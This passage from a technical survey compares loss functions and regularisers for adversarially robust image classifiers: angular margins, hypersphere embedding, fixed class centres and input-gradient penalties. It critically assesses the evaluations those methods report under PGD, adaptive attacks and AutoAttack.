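The term $\rho$ acts like a required logit margin. It is close to zero when one wrong class has a much higher logit than the other wrong classes, and reaches its maximum, $\log(K-1)$, when all wrong classes have the same logit. For CIFAR-100, the maximum is about 4.6.

Kobayashi's regulariser raises $\rho$ by making the wrong classes' logits more equal. It applies a softmax to those logits alone and penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over both directions, between the result and a uniform distribution. The penalty's weight stays at 0.3 throughout training and needs no schedule. A 13-layer network on CIFAR-100 had a clean error of 28.6% with ordinary softmax and 27.3% with the penalty, averaged over three runs. Label smoothing, which moves a small part of each label's probability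 to the other classes, also raises $\rho$, but its best error was 28.5%.

This method enlarges the logit margin, not the angle. It only partly limits the scale problem. Doubling all the logits doubles the differences among the wrong classes and so raises the penalty, but raising only the true class's logit leaves the penalty unchanged. With two classes there is only one wrong logit, so $\rho$ is always zero and the penalty has no effect.

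Angular losses have become standard in face recognition. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) write in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* that new loss functions account for more publications than any of the field's other key innovations. Recent designs mostly change which examples get the margin or how it enters the loss.

Zheng's ExpFace loss is meant for datasets with wrong labels. Zheng observed that correctly labelled photographs gather at medium angles during training, while wrongly labelled ones move towards very small or very large angles. The loss therefore uses the target logit $s\cos\big(\pi(\theta/\pi)^m\big)$ with an exponent $m$ below 1. With $m=0.7$, it adds 14° to an angle of 10°, 23° to one of 40° and only 3° to one of 170°. Its target logit falls over the whole range of angles, unlike ArcFace's.

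*Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (Koutsianos, Mosner and colleagues, 2025) expresses the margin as a prior probability. Its Q-Margin loss gives every wrong class a prior weight of 1 and the true class a weight of $e^{-sm}$, about 0.00003 for $s=30$ and $m=0.35$. Multiplying $e^{s\cos\theta_y}$ by this weight gives $e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}$, so with an ordinary softmax the result is exactly CosFace. Koutsianos and colleagues replace the softmax with a function that can assign a probability of exactly zero, which saves memory when there are millions of identities. When they put an ArcFace margin directly into the logits of this loss, the true class often got a probability of zero early in training. They fixed this by pausing training after a few epochs and resetting each class's weight vector from the features of its examples.

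Both 2025 designs are meant for verifying faces or voices, and neither limits how far a small change to a photograph can move its features.

### From feature angles to input distances

An attacker changes the input, and the network's earlier layers determine how far the features move in response. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of these layers, so that an input change of length $r$ moves the features by at most $Lr$. Without biases in the last layer, every decision boundary in feature space is a flat surface through the origin. If $\varphi$ is the smallest angle between $h(x)$ and such a boundary, the features must move by at least $\lVert h(x)\rVert\sin\varphi$ to change the prediction. Any perturbation $\delta$ that changes it therefore satisfies

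$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2\;\ge\;\frac{\lVert h(x)\rVert_2\,\sin\varphi}{L}$$

Large-margin softmax losses increase $\varphi$. They put no limit on $L$, so the right-hand side can shrink while $\varphi$ grows.

A small example shows this happening to the input-space margin itself. Let the inputs have two coordinates, with one example of class 1 at $(1,\,0.1)$ and one of class 2 at $(-1,\,-0.1)$. The features are $h=(1+u,\;1-u)$, where $u$ depends on the input, and the weight vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, again 90° apart. The network predicts class 1 when $u$ is positive. Three choices of $u$ give these results for both examples, using the CosFace loss with $s=30$ and $m=0.35$:

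| $u$ | $L$ | Angle to own class | Angle to boundary | Loss | Input-space margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3\,x_1$ | 0.42 | 28° | 17° | 0.17 | 1 |
| $8\,x_2$ | 11.3 | 6° | 39° | 0.0000001 | 0.1 |
| $0.8\,x_1$ | 1.13 | 6° | 39° | 0.0000001 | 1 |

The second network has more than twice the first's angle to the boundary and almost no loss, but only a tenth of the first's input-space margin. A perturbation of length 0.2 can change both of the second network's predictions but neither of the first's. The second and third networks compute identical features for both examples, so no loss that depends only on these features and the last layer can be lower for the third network, although its input-space margin is ten times larger than the second's.

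Weight decay would penalise it less, because its weight is 0.8 rather than 8. But if a batch-normalisation layer first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$, both networks need a weight of 0.8 and receive the same penalty.

Rescaling the features to length $s$ does not help either. To first order, a change in the features turns them by an angle proportional to the size of the change divided by their length before rescaling. The same change therefore turns a feature vector that was a tenth as long by ten times the angle.

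Guo and Zhang conclude that these losses do not necessarily maximise the input-space margin, because deep networks distort distances between inputs and features. One response they describe is to force the middle layers to be contractions, which never increase the distance between two points. With $L\le1$, the bound guarantees an input-space margin of at least $\lVert h(x)\rVert\sin\varphi$.

The angular losses ignore how much a network amplifies input perturbations, so the clean-accuracy gains of L-Softmax are not evidence of robustness. Robustness can only be tested by attacking the trained networks. Adversarial training is sensitive to this amplification because it computes the loss on perturbed inputs. Hypersphere embedding combines adversarial training with normalised features and an angular margin.

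## Normalised features and fixed class centres in robust training

Two of the three small networks compared above had almost no CosFace loss, although their input-space margins were 0.1 and 1. Adversarial training can distinguish them because it computes the loss on attacked inputs. When an attacker moves each example by 0.2 in the worst direction, the loss rises to about 37 for the network with the 0.1 margin but stays below 0.00001 for the other. An angular margin may therefore improve robustness more when training also includes an attack on the inputs.

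### Hypersphere embedding

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, combined the two. Their method rescales the feature vector $h$ and every class's weight vector $w_k$ to length 1 and drops the biases, so that each logit is simply $\cos\theta_k$. The attack and the training step then use different losses:

$$\text{attack:}\;\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(\cos\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\qquad\text{training:}\;\; \mathrm{CE}\big(s\,(\cos\theta(x+\delta)-m\,1_y),\,y\big)$$

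Here $\cos\theta$ is the vector of all $K$ cosines, and $1_y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The training loss is CosFace, with $s=15$ and $m=0.2$ on CIFAR-10. The attack uses the cosines without the scale or the margin, and this affects the results.

Pang and colleagues added the method to ordinary adversarial training, TRADES, and adversarial logit pairing (ALP). ALP trains on clean and perturbed images together and penalises differences between their logits.

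### The argument from gradients

An attack step roughly follows the gradient of the logit difference between the true class $y$ and the wrong class $j$ that the attack is approaching. Without biases, this difference is $\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is now the angle between $h$ and $w_y-w_j$. Its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_x\big(\lVert h\rVert\cos\varphi\big)=\cos\varphi\,\nabla_x\lVert h\rVert+\lVert h\rVert\,\nabla_x\cos\varphi$$

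The prediction depends on the sign of $\cos\varphi$ and not on the length of $h$. Pang and colleagues conclude that an ordinary attack wastes part of every step on shortening the features, and that normalisation prevents this. They tested this on a WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers, after standard training. Two PGD steps reduced its accuracy to 50.4% with the ordinary loss and to 33.8% when the attack normalised the features.

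However, the argument does not hold for every network. Suppose the features are simply the inputs, with $\lVert x\rVert=1$ and $\varphi=30°$. The gradient of the ordinary logit difference then points directly at the boundary, which is 0.87 away. The gradient of $\cos\varphi$ is perpendicular to $x$, and a straight step along it reaches the boundary only after 1.73. Even an attack that follows this gradient in tiny steps travels 1.05. Whether an attack gains anything by changing the feature length depends on how the earlier layers map inputs to features, so support for the claim comes from the experiment rather than the derivation.

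The same two parts appear in the gradient that updates the network's parameters. Examples with long feature vectors dominate this gradient, which is a form of the scale problem that normalising the features prevents. Because a cosine cannot exceed 1, well-learned examples also lose influence to hard ones, which in adversarial training are mostly the perturbed images. Pang and colleagues found that the ratio of the loss gradient's size on perturbed images to its size on the clean originals was higher with hypersphere embedding.

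Normalising the weights is meant to correct an imbalance between classes. An untargeted attack, which succeeds if it produces any wrong label, is more likely to make a classifier label a dog as a cat than as a plane. Without normalisation, the length of each class's weight vector depends on how many easy examples the class has and on which classes the attacks lead to. Pang and colleagues expect these lengths to oscillate during training. Normalisation fixes the lengths, so the imbalance can affect only the directions of the weight vectors.

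A drawback of the cosine is that its slope is steepest at $\varphi=90°$, so an example that the attack has only just pushed across the boundary counts for more than one pushed far beyond it. Replacing each $\cos\theta_k$ with $-\theta_k$, whose slope is constant, raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 59.4% to 59.9% with ordinary adversarial training but lowered it slightly with TRADES and ALP, which also train on clean images.

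### Results and the missing scale

On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 networks for 100 epochs using ten-step attacks bounded by 8/255. The feature attack in the table targets the network's features instead of its output probabilities.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Feature attack | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.8% | 54.0% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 51.2% |
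| With hypersphere embedding | 86.2% | 59.4% | 57.6% | 52.9% | 54.5% |
| ALP | 87.2% | 52.3% | 50.1% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| With hypersphere embedding | 89.9% | 57.7% | 51.8% | 48.6% | 51.9% |
| TRADES | 84.6% | 56.5% | 54.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| With hypersphere embedding | 84.9% | 62.0% | 60.8% | 58.1% | 53.5% |

Under 500-step PGD, hypersphere embedding adds about six points to the accuracy of adversarial training and TRADES. Under the other two attacks, which do not maximise cross-entropy, the gains are smaller and sometimes negative. If each network is judged by its lowest accuracy across the three attacks, hypersphere embedding does not improve ALP or TRADES.

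Pang and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. Their attack runs PGD on the training loss, including $s$ and $m$. With 500 steps, it reduced the accuracy of adversarial training with hypersphere embedding from 57.6% to 52.5%. Plain adversarial training had 51.6% accuracy under ordinary PGD, so the advantage of adding hypersphere embedding shrinks from 6.0 points to 0.9.

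The gradient of the training loss shows where the difference comes from:

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=-s\sum_{j\ne y}p_j\,\nabla_x\big(\cos\theta_y-\cos\theta_j\big)$$

The margin $m$ multiplies the probabilities $p_j$ of all wrong classes by the same factor, so it changes neither the direction of the gradient nor the steps of L-infinity PGD. The cause must therefore be the scale $s$. Suppose the nearest wrong class has a cosine of 0.3 and the other eight have −0.2. With $s=15$, the nearest class receives 99.6% of the weight in the sum, and the attack moves the input almost entirely towards that class. With bare cosines ($s=1$), it receives only 17%, and the attack moves the input towards a mixture of all nine classes. The derivation above assumes that one wrong class dominates, which is not true with bare cosines.

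The ablations fit this explanation. Accuracy under ordinary 20-step PGD was 54.0% with no normalisation, 54.5% with only the features normalised, 53.9% with only the weights normalised and 59.0% with both. If either length is free, the network can enlarge its logits during training. The gain appears only when both are fixed and the logits are just cosines, so most of it probably comes from a weaker attack. Adding the angular margin raised accuracy to 59.4%.

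With TRADES, the margin mattered more. Raising $m$ from 0 to 0.2 increased clean accuracy from 82.5% to 84.9% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 60.4% to 62.0%, but at $m=0.5$ both fell, to 74.7% and 56.3%. Changing the scale mostly raised one kind of accuracy while lowering the other. At $s=1$, clean accuracy was 89.3% and robust accuracy was 50.3%. At $s=20$, however, both were lower than at $s=15$.

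The difference was also small under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs on randomly perturbed images. After 80 iterations, hypersphere embedding was 0.3 points ahead with adversarial training and with TRADES, and 1.3 points behind with ALP.

The method lengthened fast adversarial training on CIFAR-10 only from 11.4 to 11.5 minutes and raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 46.4% to 52.6%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50's corresponding accuracy rose from 31.4% to 39.9% at a bound of 4/255. Pang and colleagues report no adaptive attack for these experiments, so the same doubt applies to these results.

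Under AutoAttack, a WRN-34-10 with hypersphere embedding reached 53.2% robust and 86.3% clean accuracy. The network was newly trained for this test with a weight-decay coefficient of $5\times10^{-4}$, and no result was given for plain adversarial training at that setting. A slightly different coefficient can change robust accuracy by several points, so the 53.2% figure does not isolate the effect of hypersphere embedding. Liu and Chan later reran hypersphere embedding under stronger attacks in a comparison on wide residual networks. A follow-up, *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023), adds two penalties on angles, because existing adversarial training methods do not use the angular information that normalisation provides.

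### Fixed class centres

Some of the same researchers had earlier abandoned softmax in training altogether. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which gives each class a fixed point $\mu_k$ in feature space and penalises the squared distance to it:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h(x)-\mu_y\rVert_2^2$$

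All centres have the same length $C$ and are placed so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. For three classes, they form an equilateral triangle. The construction starts with unit vectors, the first of which is $\mu_1=(1,0)$. Every pair must have an inner product of −1/2, so the other two vectors have first coordinate −1/2 and, because their length is 1, second coordinates $\pm\sqrt3/2$. Multiplying by $C=10$, the value used in the experiments, gives the centres $(10,0)$, $(-5,\,8.66)$ and $(-5,\,-8.66)$. The network predicts the class with the nearest centre, and each centre is 8.66 from the decision boundary.

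The centre loss reaches its minimum at a definite point, whereas training can always lower cross-entropy by moving features farther out. Pang and colleagues expect the centre loss to pack the features of each class densely together. They link density to robustness through earlier work which found that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. They reason that if many training features lie close to a given one, there may be enough examples locally for robust learning. But like the angular losses, the centre loss does not limit how far a small input change can move a feature.

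The following results are for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 under untargeted 50-step PGD. The attacks on networks trained with the centre loss maximise that loss instead of cross-entropy.

| Training | Clean | Bound 8/255 | Bound 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Standard, random fixed centres | 92.3% | 18.4% | 11.6% |
| Standard, optimal fixed centres | 92.7% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
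| Adversarial (untargeted), cross-entropy | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Adversarial (untargeted), optimal centres | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% |
| Adversarial (targeted), cross-entropy | 83.7% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Adversarial (targeted), optimal centres | 83.0% | 53.5% | 45.1% |

A rise from 3.6% to 24.8% without adversarial training and with almost no loss of clean accuracy would be remarkable. Pang and colleagues also ran SPSA with increasingly large samples. Accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, approaching the PGD result, and they took this as a sign that PGD's gradients were not misleading.

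However, their untargeted objective can increase more when the prediction stays the same than when it changes. In the three-class example, moving a feature from $(10,0)$ to $(20,0)$ raises the loss from 0 to 50 without changing the prediction, while moving it to the nearest point on the boundary raises the loss only to 37.5. An attack that maximises this loss may therefore push features in a harmless direction. There is a sign of this in the published numbers. At a bound of 16/255, the untargeted attack left the standard network with 17.5% accuracy, but a targeted attack, aimed at a chosen wrong class, left it with 13.4%. Every successful targeted attack also counts as an untargeted success, so 17.5% was certainly too high an estimate of the network's robust accuracy.

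In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including the centre loss. Their lessons for the centre loss are to choose an objective that makes the attack easier and to try more than one algorithm to optimise it. For most of the thirteen defences, their attacks reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model. They stress that some versions of these techniques may still improve robustness, but that showing this requires a strong adaptive evaluation. The 24.8% figure therefore no longer supports the claim that the centre loss moves the decision boundary away from the images.

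The results with adversarial training are harder to judge. Fixed centres could plausibly help, because pulling a clean image and its perturbed version towards the same centre also pulls their features towards each other. With untargeted training attacks, the gain at 8/255 was 1.1 points. The much larger gain with targeted training attacks looks suspicious, because doubling the bound lowered accuracy by only 8 points for the network with fixed centres, compared with 32 for the cross-entropy network. The attack may be failing for reasons other than robustness.

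### A penalty on the angles between class weights

Xu, Li and Yang (2020), in *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer*, use the same arrangement of directions but let the network learn it. They consider a feature halfway between the boundaries of its class's region. To change the prediction to class $j$, an attacker has to turn it by about half the angle between $w_y$ and $w_j$, so the smallest angle between any two weight vectors should be as large as possible. For $K$ weight vectors of equal length $s$, in a feature space of at least $K-1$ dimensions, they prove that this happens exactly when

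$$w_i^\top w_j=\frac{s^2}{1-K}\quad\text{for all } i\ne j$$

They put these target values into a matrix $\Sigma$, with $s^2$ on the diagonal, and add a penalty to cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{CE}+\alpha\,\lVert WW^\top-\Sigma\rVert_2$$

The rows of $W$ are the weight vectors. The usual settings are $\alpha=100$ and $s=0.1$. Xu and colleagues also replace the final ReLU with tanh, which keeps every feature between −1 and 1. This prevents the network from lowering the loss by lengthening its features without limit.

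The result is presented as an equivalence between robustness and the angle condition, but the proof covers only the weight vectors, not the layers that compute the features. The possible gain in angle is also small. For ten classes, the best possible angle between weight vectors is 96.4°, only 6.4° wider than a right angle. For 100 classes, it is 90.6°.

Xu and colleagues report very large gains by comparison. Their WRN-34-10, trained on CIFAR-10 with the penalty but without adversarial examples, reached 94.1% clean accuracy and 78.4% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. For TRADES, they quote 84.9% and 56.6% from earlier work. On CIFAR-100, their network reached 73.8% clean accuracy and 46.5% under 100-step PGD.

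They also tested against DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and a multi-target attack that they credit to Tramèr and colleagues. DeepFool looks for a minimal perturbation, and the Carlini–Wagner attack does the same by numerical optimisation. All of these attacks depend on gradients, and the tests did not include AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack.

The tanh function may cause gradient masking. A WRN-34-10 has 640 features, so with tanh a feature vector has length at most $\sqrt{640}\approx25$. If the weights meet the penalty's target, cross-entropy cannot fall below about 0.43, even for a perfectly placed feature vector. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by pushing features towards −1 and 1, where tanh is almost flat. At an input of 10, single-precision arithmetic rounds tanh to exactly 1 and its slope to zero, so an attack receives no gradient through that feature. Xu and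 colleagues found that tanh gave higher robust accuracy than ReLU, and that the choice of $s$ strongly affected robust accuracy but had very little effect on clean accuracy. Both findings are consistent with masking but do not prove it.

Their comparison on a small convolutional network does not settle the question. On CIFAR-10, their own network had 64.9% accuracy under the multi-target attack and an adversarially trained one had 57.2%, but under 100-step PGD the figures were 56.2% and 18.9%. The multi-target attack, which was designed for fixed centres, is evidently weak against other models.

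The same experiments retested the centre loss, which kept 26.0% accuracy under the multi-target attack and 1.5% under the Carlini–Wagner attack with an L2 bound of 1. This retest may itself have been flawed. Xu and colleagues point out that ReLU features are never negative, so the network can never predict a class whose centre has only negative coordinates, such as $(-5,\,-8.66)$ above. Their MNIST network with fixed centres had a clean accuracy of 89.6%, about what a good classifier would reach if it could never predict one of the ten digits. The original CIFAR-10 network reached 92.7%, so it cannot have had this problem.

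None of the three methods constrains the layers before the last one, so after standard training a claim of robustness depends entirely on the attacks used to test it. Tramèr and colleagues refuted the claim of robustness for the centre loss, and Xu and colleagues did not test the angle penalty in a comparable way. Adversarial training does constrain the earlier layers, but with it the more credible gains from changing the final layer or its loss are only about one point.

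## Penalties on the input gradients of the logits

Changing only the last layer or its loss does not prevent the earlier layers from amplifying small changes to the input. A more direct approach is to measure this amplification and penalise it during training. The usual measure is the input gradient of a logit, $g_k(x)=\nabla_x z_k(x)$, whose entry for each pixel is the rate at which logit $k$ changes with that pixel.

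### The effective margin

A ReLU neuron outputs either its input or zero, so a ReLU network is linear around each input. Take a network with one hidden layer, weight matrices $A$ and $C$, and bias vectors $a$ and $c$. Let $D(x)$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is active at $x$ and a 0 for every other neuron. The logits are

$$z(x) = C\,D(x)\,(A x + a) + c = W(x)\,x + b(x), \qquad W(x) = C\,D(x)\,A$$

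If a change to $x$ switches no neuron on or off, $W(x)$ and $b(x)$ stay the same. Row $k$ of $W(x)$ is the input gradient $g_k(x)$. The same holds for deeper networks and convolutional networks. Liu and Chan also apply this to residual networks, provided batch normalisation uses fixed averages.

The distance formula for linear classifiers then gives the effective margin:

$$\tilde m(x) = \min_{j\ne y}\frac{z_y(x)-z_j(x)}{\lVert g_y(x)-g_j(x)\rVert_2}$$

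Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the effective margin does not have the scale problem. It equals the true L2 input-space margin if no neuron switches on or off within that distance of $x$. Otherwise it is an estimate that can be badly wrong.

The gradient at a single point can miss a weakness that gradients at nearby points reveal, as in the fragile network of Vardi and colleagues. Both their robust and fragile networks give every training example a score of 1, and at each example only that example's own neuron is active. The gradient of the score has length 0.2 in the robust network and 0.1 in the fragile one, so their effective margins are 5 and 10, but their true margins are 5 and about 1.4. In the fragile network, the gradient omits the other 99 neurons because they are exactly at the threshold of activation, where software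 conventionally sets the ReLU's slope to zero. A little random noise on the inputs would activate about half of them and reduce the effective margin to about 1.4.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned the estimate into a guarantee by using the steepest gradient difference in a whole ball around $x$. For a predicted class $c$, the prediction cannot change within the distance

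$$\max_{R>0}\;\min\Big(R,\;\min_{j\ne c}\frac{z_c(x)-z_j(x)}{\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le R}\lVert g_c(x')-g_j(x')\rVert}\Big)$$

The proof adds up the changes in the logit difference along the straight path from $x$ to the perturbed input. It assumes smooth logits, but the same calculation ranks the two ReLU networks correctly, giving 5 for the robust one and 1 for the fragile one. For real networks the inner maximum is hard to bound. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a bound for networks with one hidden layer and noted that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. Most training methods therefore use only the gradient at $x$.

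### A hinge loss on the estimated distance

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, put the estimated distance directly into the training loss. For each wrong class $i$, the loss is

$$\max\Big(0,\;\gamma-\frac{z_y(x)-z_i(x)}{\lVert g_y(x)-g_i(x)\rVert_q}\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the required distance. With $\gamma=1$, an example 0.6 from the boundary has a loss of 0.4 if it is on the correct side and 1.6 if it is on the wrong side. Beyond the distance $\gamma$ the loss is zero. The total over the wrong classes is either their sum or their maximum.

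The subscript $q$ makes the loss usable for different attack norms. Hölder's inequality extends the earlier derivation of the L2 distance to other norms. To measure distance in the $p$-norm, the denominator must use the $q$-norm, called its dual, where $1/p+1/q=1$. For the earlier linear example, with a logit margin of 3 and a gradient difference of $(3,4)$:

| Distance measured in | Norm in the denominator | Value | Distance |
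|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | L2 | 5 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | L1 | 7 | 0.43 |
| L1 | L-infinity | 4 | 0.75 |

Elsayed and colleagues also apply the loss to hidden layers. They replace $x$ with the output $h_\ell$ of layer $\ell$, take the gradients with respect to $h_\ell$, and sum the losses over the chosen layers. Only the input-layer term is directly relevant to the margin in input space, because $h_\ell$ can be far from the boundary in its own space while earlier layers amplify small changes to the input.

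The required distances were far larger than the largest possible distance between two images. On MNIST, $\gamma$ was 200 or 1,000, although two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most 1 apart in the L-infinity norm and 28 apart in the L2 norm. The hinge on the input layer can therefore reach zero only if the linear estimate is far too large. For almost all examples, the loss is $\gamma$ minus the estimated distance, so distant examples count as much as close ones. In a linear classifier, maximising the average distance leads to the nearest-centroid boundary rather than the maximum-margin one. Elsayed and colleagues added a small cross-entropy term, which gives examples near the boundary somewhat more weight.

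### Holding the denominator constant

The loss contains gradients, so training has to differentiate them again with respect to the network's parameters. To avoid this, Elsayed and colleagues recompute the denominator at every step but treat it as a constant in backpropagation. Training then took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy. On MNIST, this shortcut gave almost the same accuracy as the full derivative, which needed much more memory.

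The shortcut of holding the denominator constant brings back part of the scale problem. In the linear example, with $x=(0.6,0.3)$ and the weight difference $w=(3,4)$, the distance is $w^\top x/\lVert w\rVert$. Its full derivative with respect to $w$ is $(0.048,-0.036)$, which is perpendicular to $w$ and so turns the boundary without lengthening $w$. With the denominator held constant, the derivative is $(0.12,0.06)$. Its component perpendicular to $w$ still has length 0.06, but it also has a component of length 0.12 along $w$, which lengthens $w$. The longer $w$ becomes, the less each later step turns the boundary. In a deep network, the shortcut also removes the only part of the derivative that would flatten the function around the data.

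Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, tested the shortcut in their own margin penalty, which uses an attack to estimate the distance. On MNIST, a multilayer perceptron had a clean error of 1.79% without the penalty, 1.46% with the gradients held constant and 0.90% with the full derivative. Their version of Elsayed and colleagues' loss had an error above 1.46%. These results contradict the finding that the shortcut makes little difference, although the two penalties differ and Yan and colleagues were testing a competitor's method. Neither comparison measured robust accuracy.

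### What the hinge loss achieved

On the full datasets, clean accuracy was about the same with the margin loss as with cross-entropy, at 99.4% on MNIST and about 90% on CIFAR-10. The margin loss helped more when training data were scarce or mislabelled. With wrong labels on 80% of the MNIST training images, its L2 version reached 96.4% on the test set, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy.

The robustness results date from before AutoAttack. Elsayed and colleagues used FGSM and an iterated version of it, generating adversarial examples either on the tested network or on another network. With examples transferred from another network at a bound of 0.1 on MNIST, accuracy was 67% for cross-entropy and 90% for the best margin network. On CIFAR-10, the gain at the same bound was about 14 points. On ImageNet, accuracy under FGSM on the tested network was 33% with cross-entropy and 44% with the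 margin loss.

These attacks were weak. An ImageNet network trained with ordinary cross-entropy has practically no robustness, so an attack that leaves it with 33% accuracy at such a large bound misses most of the adversarial examples. The margin networks may also have had larger logits, which the shortcut favours and which can mask gradients. Transferred examples avoid gradient masking, but they give only a loose upper bound on robust accuracy because they were made for another network's boundary. The results are consistent with a boundary that moved away from the data, but weaker attack gradients could explain part of the gains.

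### EMR: penalising every logit's gradient

Effective margin regularisation (EMR), the method that Liu and Chan proposed in 2022, keeps cross-entropy as the loss and penalises the gradients separately. Over a batch of $B$ examples the objective is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(\mathrm{CE}(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert g_k(x_i)\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

The penalty targets the scale problem. If the bias is treated as one more weight, logit $k$ is the product of the input's length, the gradient's length and the cosine of the angle between them. Input lengths are roughly fixed and the penalty grows with gradient length, so training has to lower cross-entropy mainly by changing the angles.

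For a linear classifier, $g_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$ at every input, so EMR is the same as weight decay on the weights. The two differ in deep networks, where the parameter norm does not determine the slopes of the logits around the data. EMR penalises those slopes directly. Liu and Chan still combine it with weight decay, which they regard as controlling the model's overall complexity.

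However, EMR penalises slopes only at the points where training computes them. In the example from Vardi and colleagues, the squared gradient of the score is 0.01 for the fragile network and 0.04 for the robust one, so EMR on the clean training examples would favour the fragile network, as weight decay does. Computing the penalty at perturbed inputs reduces this risk, and Liu and Chan do this when they combine EMR with adversarial training. With TRADES, they compared computing the penalty on clean and on adversarial images, and the adversarial images gave slightly higher robust accuracy but slightly lower clean accuracy.

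The exact penalty needs one backward pass per class. For class $k$, the algorithm sums logit $k$ over the batch and differentiates the sum with respect to all the inputs. Since each example's logits depend only on that example, this gives every $g_k(x_i)$ in a single pass. CIFAR-10 needs ten passes per batch, and ImageNet would need a thousand.

### The cheaper form

For larger networks Liu and Chan replace the $K$ gradients with one. They form a weighted mean of the logits and penalise its gradient:

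$$\Big\lVert\nabla_x\sum_k p_k z_k(x)\Big\rVert_2^2=\Big\lVert\sum_k p_k\,g_k(x)\Big\rVert_2^2,\qquad p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}$$

The weights $p_k$ come from a softmax with temperature $t$, and the algorithm treats them as constants when it differentiates. A very low temperature puts all the weight on the predicted class, so the penalty is the squared norm of that class's gradient, while a very high temperature gives every class the same weight.

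Expanding the square gives the terms $p_k^2\lVert g_k\rVert^2$, which resemble the exact penalty, and the products $p_jp_k\,g_j^\top g_k$ for every pair of different classes. Liu and Chan consider the products helpful because reducing them makes the gradients of different classes less similar. On the two small networks they tested, the approximate penalty worked about as well as the exact one with adversarial training, but with standard training on MNIST it gave robust accuracy ten points lower.

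Batch normalisation also complicates the penalty, because in training mode it uses the mean and variance of the current batch. Each example's logits then depend on the other images in the batch, and the gradients of different examples mix. Liu and Chan switch the network to evaluation mode only for the penalty, so that it uses running averages from earlier batches. This gives each example its own linear map again and is faster to compute.

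On a WRN-34-10 with a batch of 128 images, one step of adversarial training took 2.46 seconds without the penalty and 3.22 seconds with the faster form of it, an increase of 31%. For TRADES, the time rose from 2.93 to 3.67 seconds. Adversarial training with hypersphere embedding took less time, at 2.75 seconds per step, but the embedding's normalisation also adds some computation when the trained network is in use, whereas EMR adds none.

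### Penalising the loss gradient or the Jacobian

Ross and Doshi-Velez had earlier proposed to penalise the input gradient of the loss. This gradient combines the differences between the logits' gradients:

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=\sum_{k\ne y}p_k\,(g_k-g_y)$$

Here $p_k$ is the ordinary softmax probability. Only one extra gradient is needed, however many classes there are, and the differences are the same ones that determine the effective margin. But each difference is multiplied by a wrong class's probability, which shrinks as the logits grow. Doubling the weights in the linear example shows the effect on each penalty:

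| Quantity | Original weights | Doubled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hinge loss with $\gamma=1$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exact EMR penalty, without $\lambda$ | 15 | 60 |
| Squared norm of the loss gradient | 0.056 | 0.0006 |

For a linear classifier with two classes, enlarging the weights lowers both cross-entropy and the loss-gradient penalty once the logit margin exceeds about 1.28. The loss-gradient penalty acts on examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, but has little effect on confident correct predictions. EMR penalises larger weights whatever the margin.

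*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) notes that loss-gradient penalties had not previously matched multi-step adversarial training. It estimates the penalty from the difference in loss between two nearby points, which avoids a second differentiation and makes training on ImageNet feasible. The resulting networks were competitive with adversarially trained ones and took much less time to train, and tests with gradient-free attacks showed no sign of gradient masking.

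The best evidence comes from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), which measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. A Swin Transformer, a recent type of image classifier, was trained on clean ImageNet images with a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient. It reached 51.6% robust accuracy at an L-infinity bound of 4/255, compared with 56.1% for the best adversarially trained network and 0% for one with ordinary training. Its training took 60% as much computation as adversarial training with three-step PGD. The paper attributes part of this result to modern architectures, which make the network's function smoother. This is consistent with the example of the two ReLU networks, because a small gradient at one point limits the nearby gradients only if the slope changes gradually. However, when Liu and Chan added a loss-gradient penalty to adversarial training,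 robust accuracy changed little.

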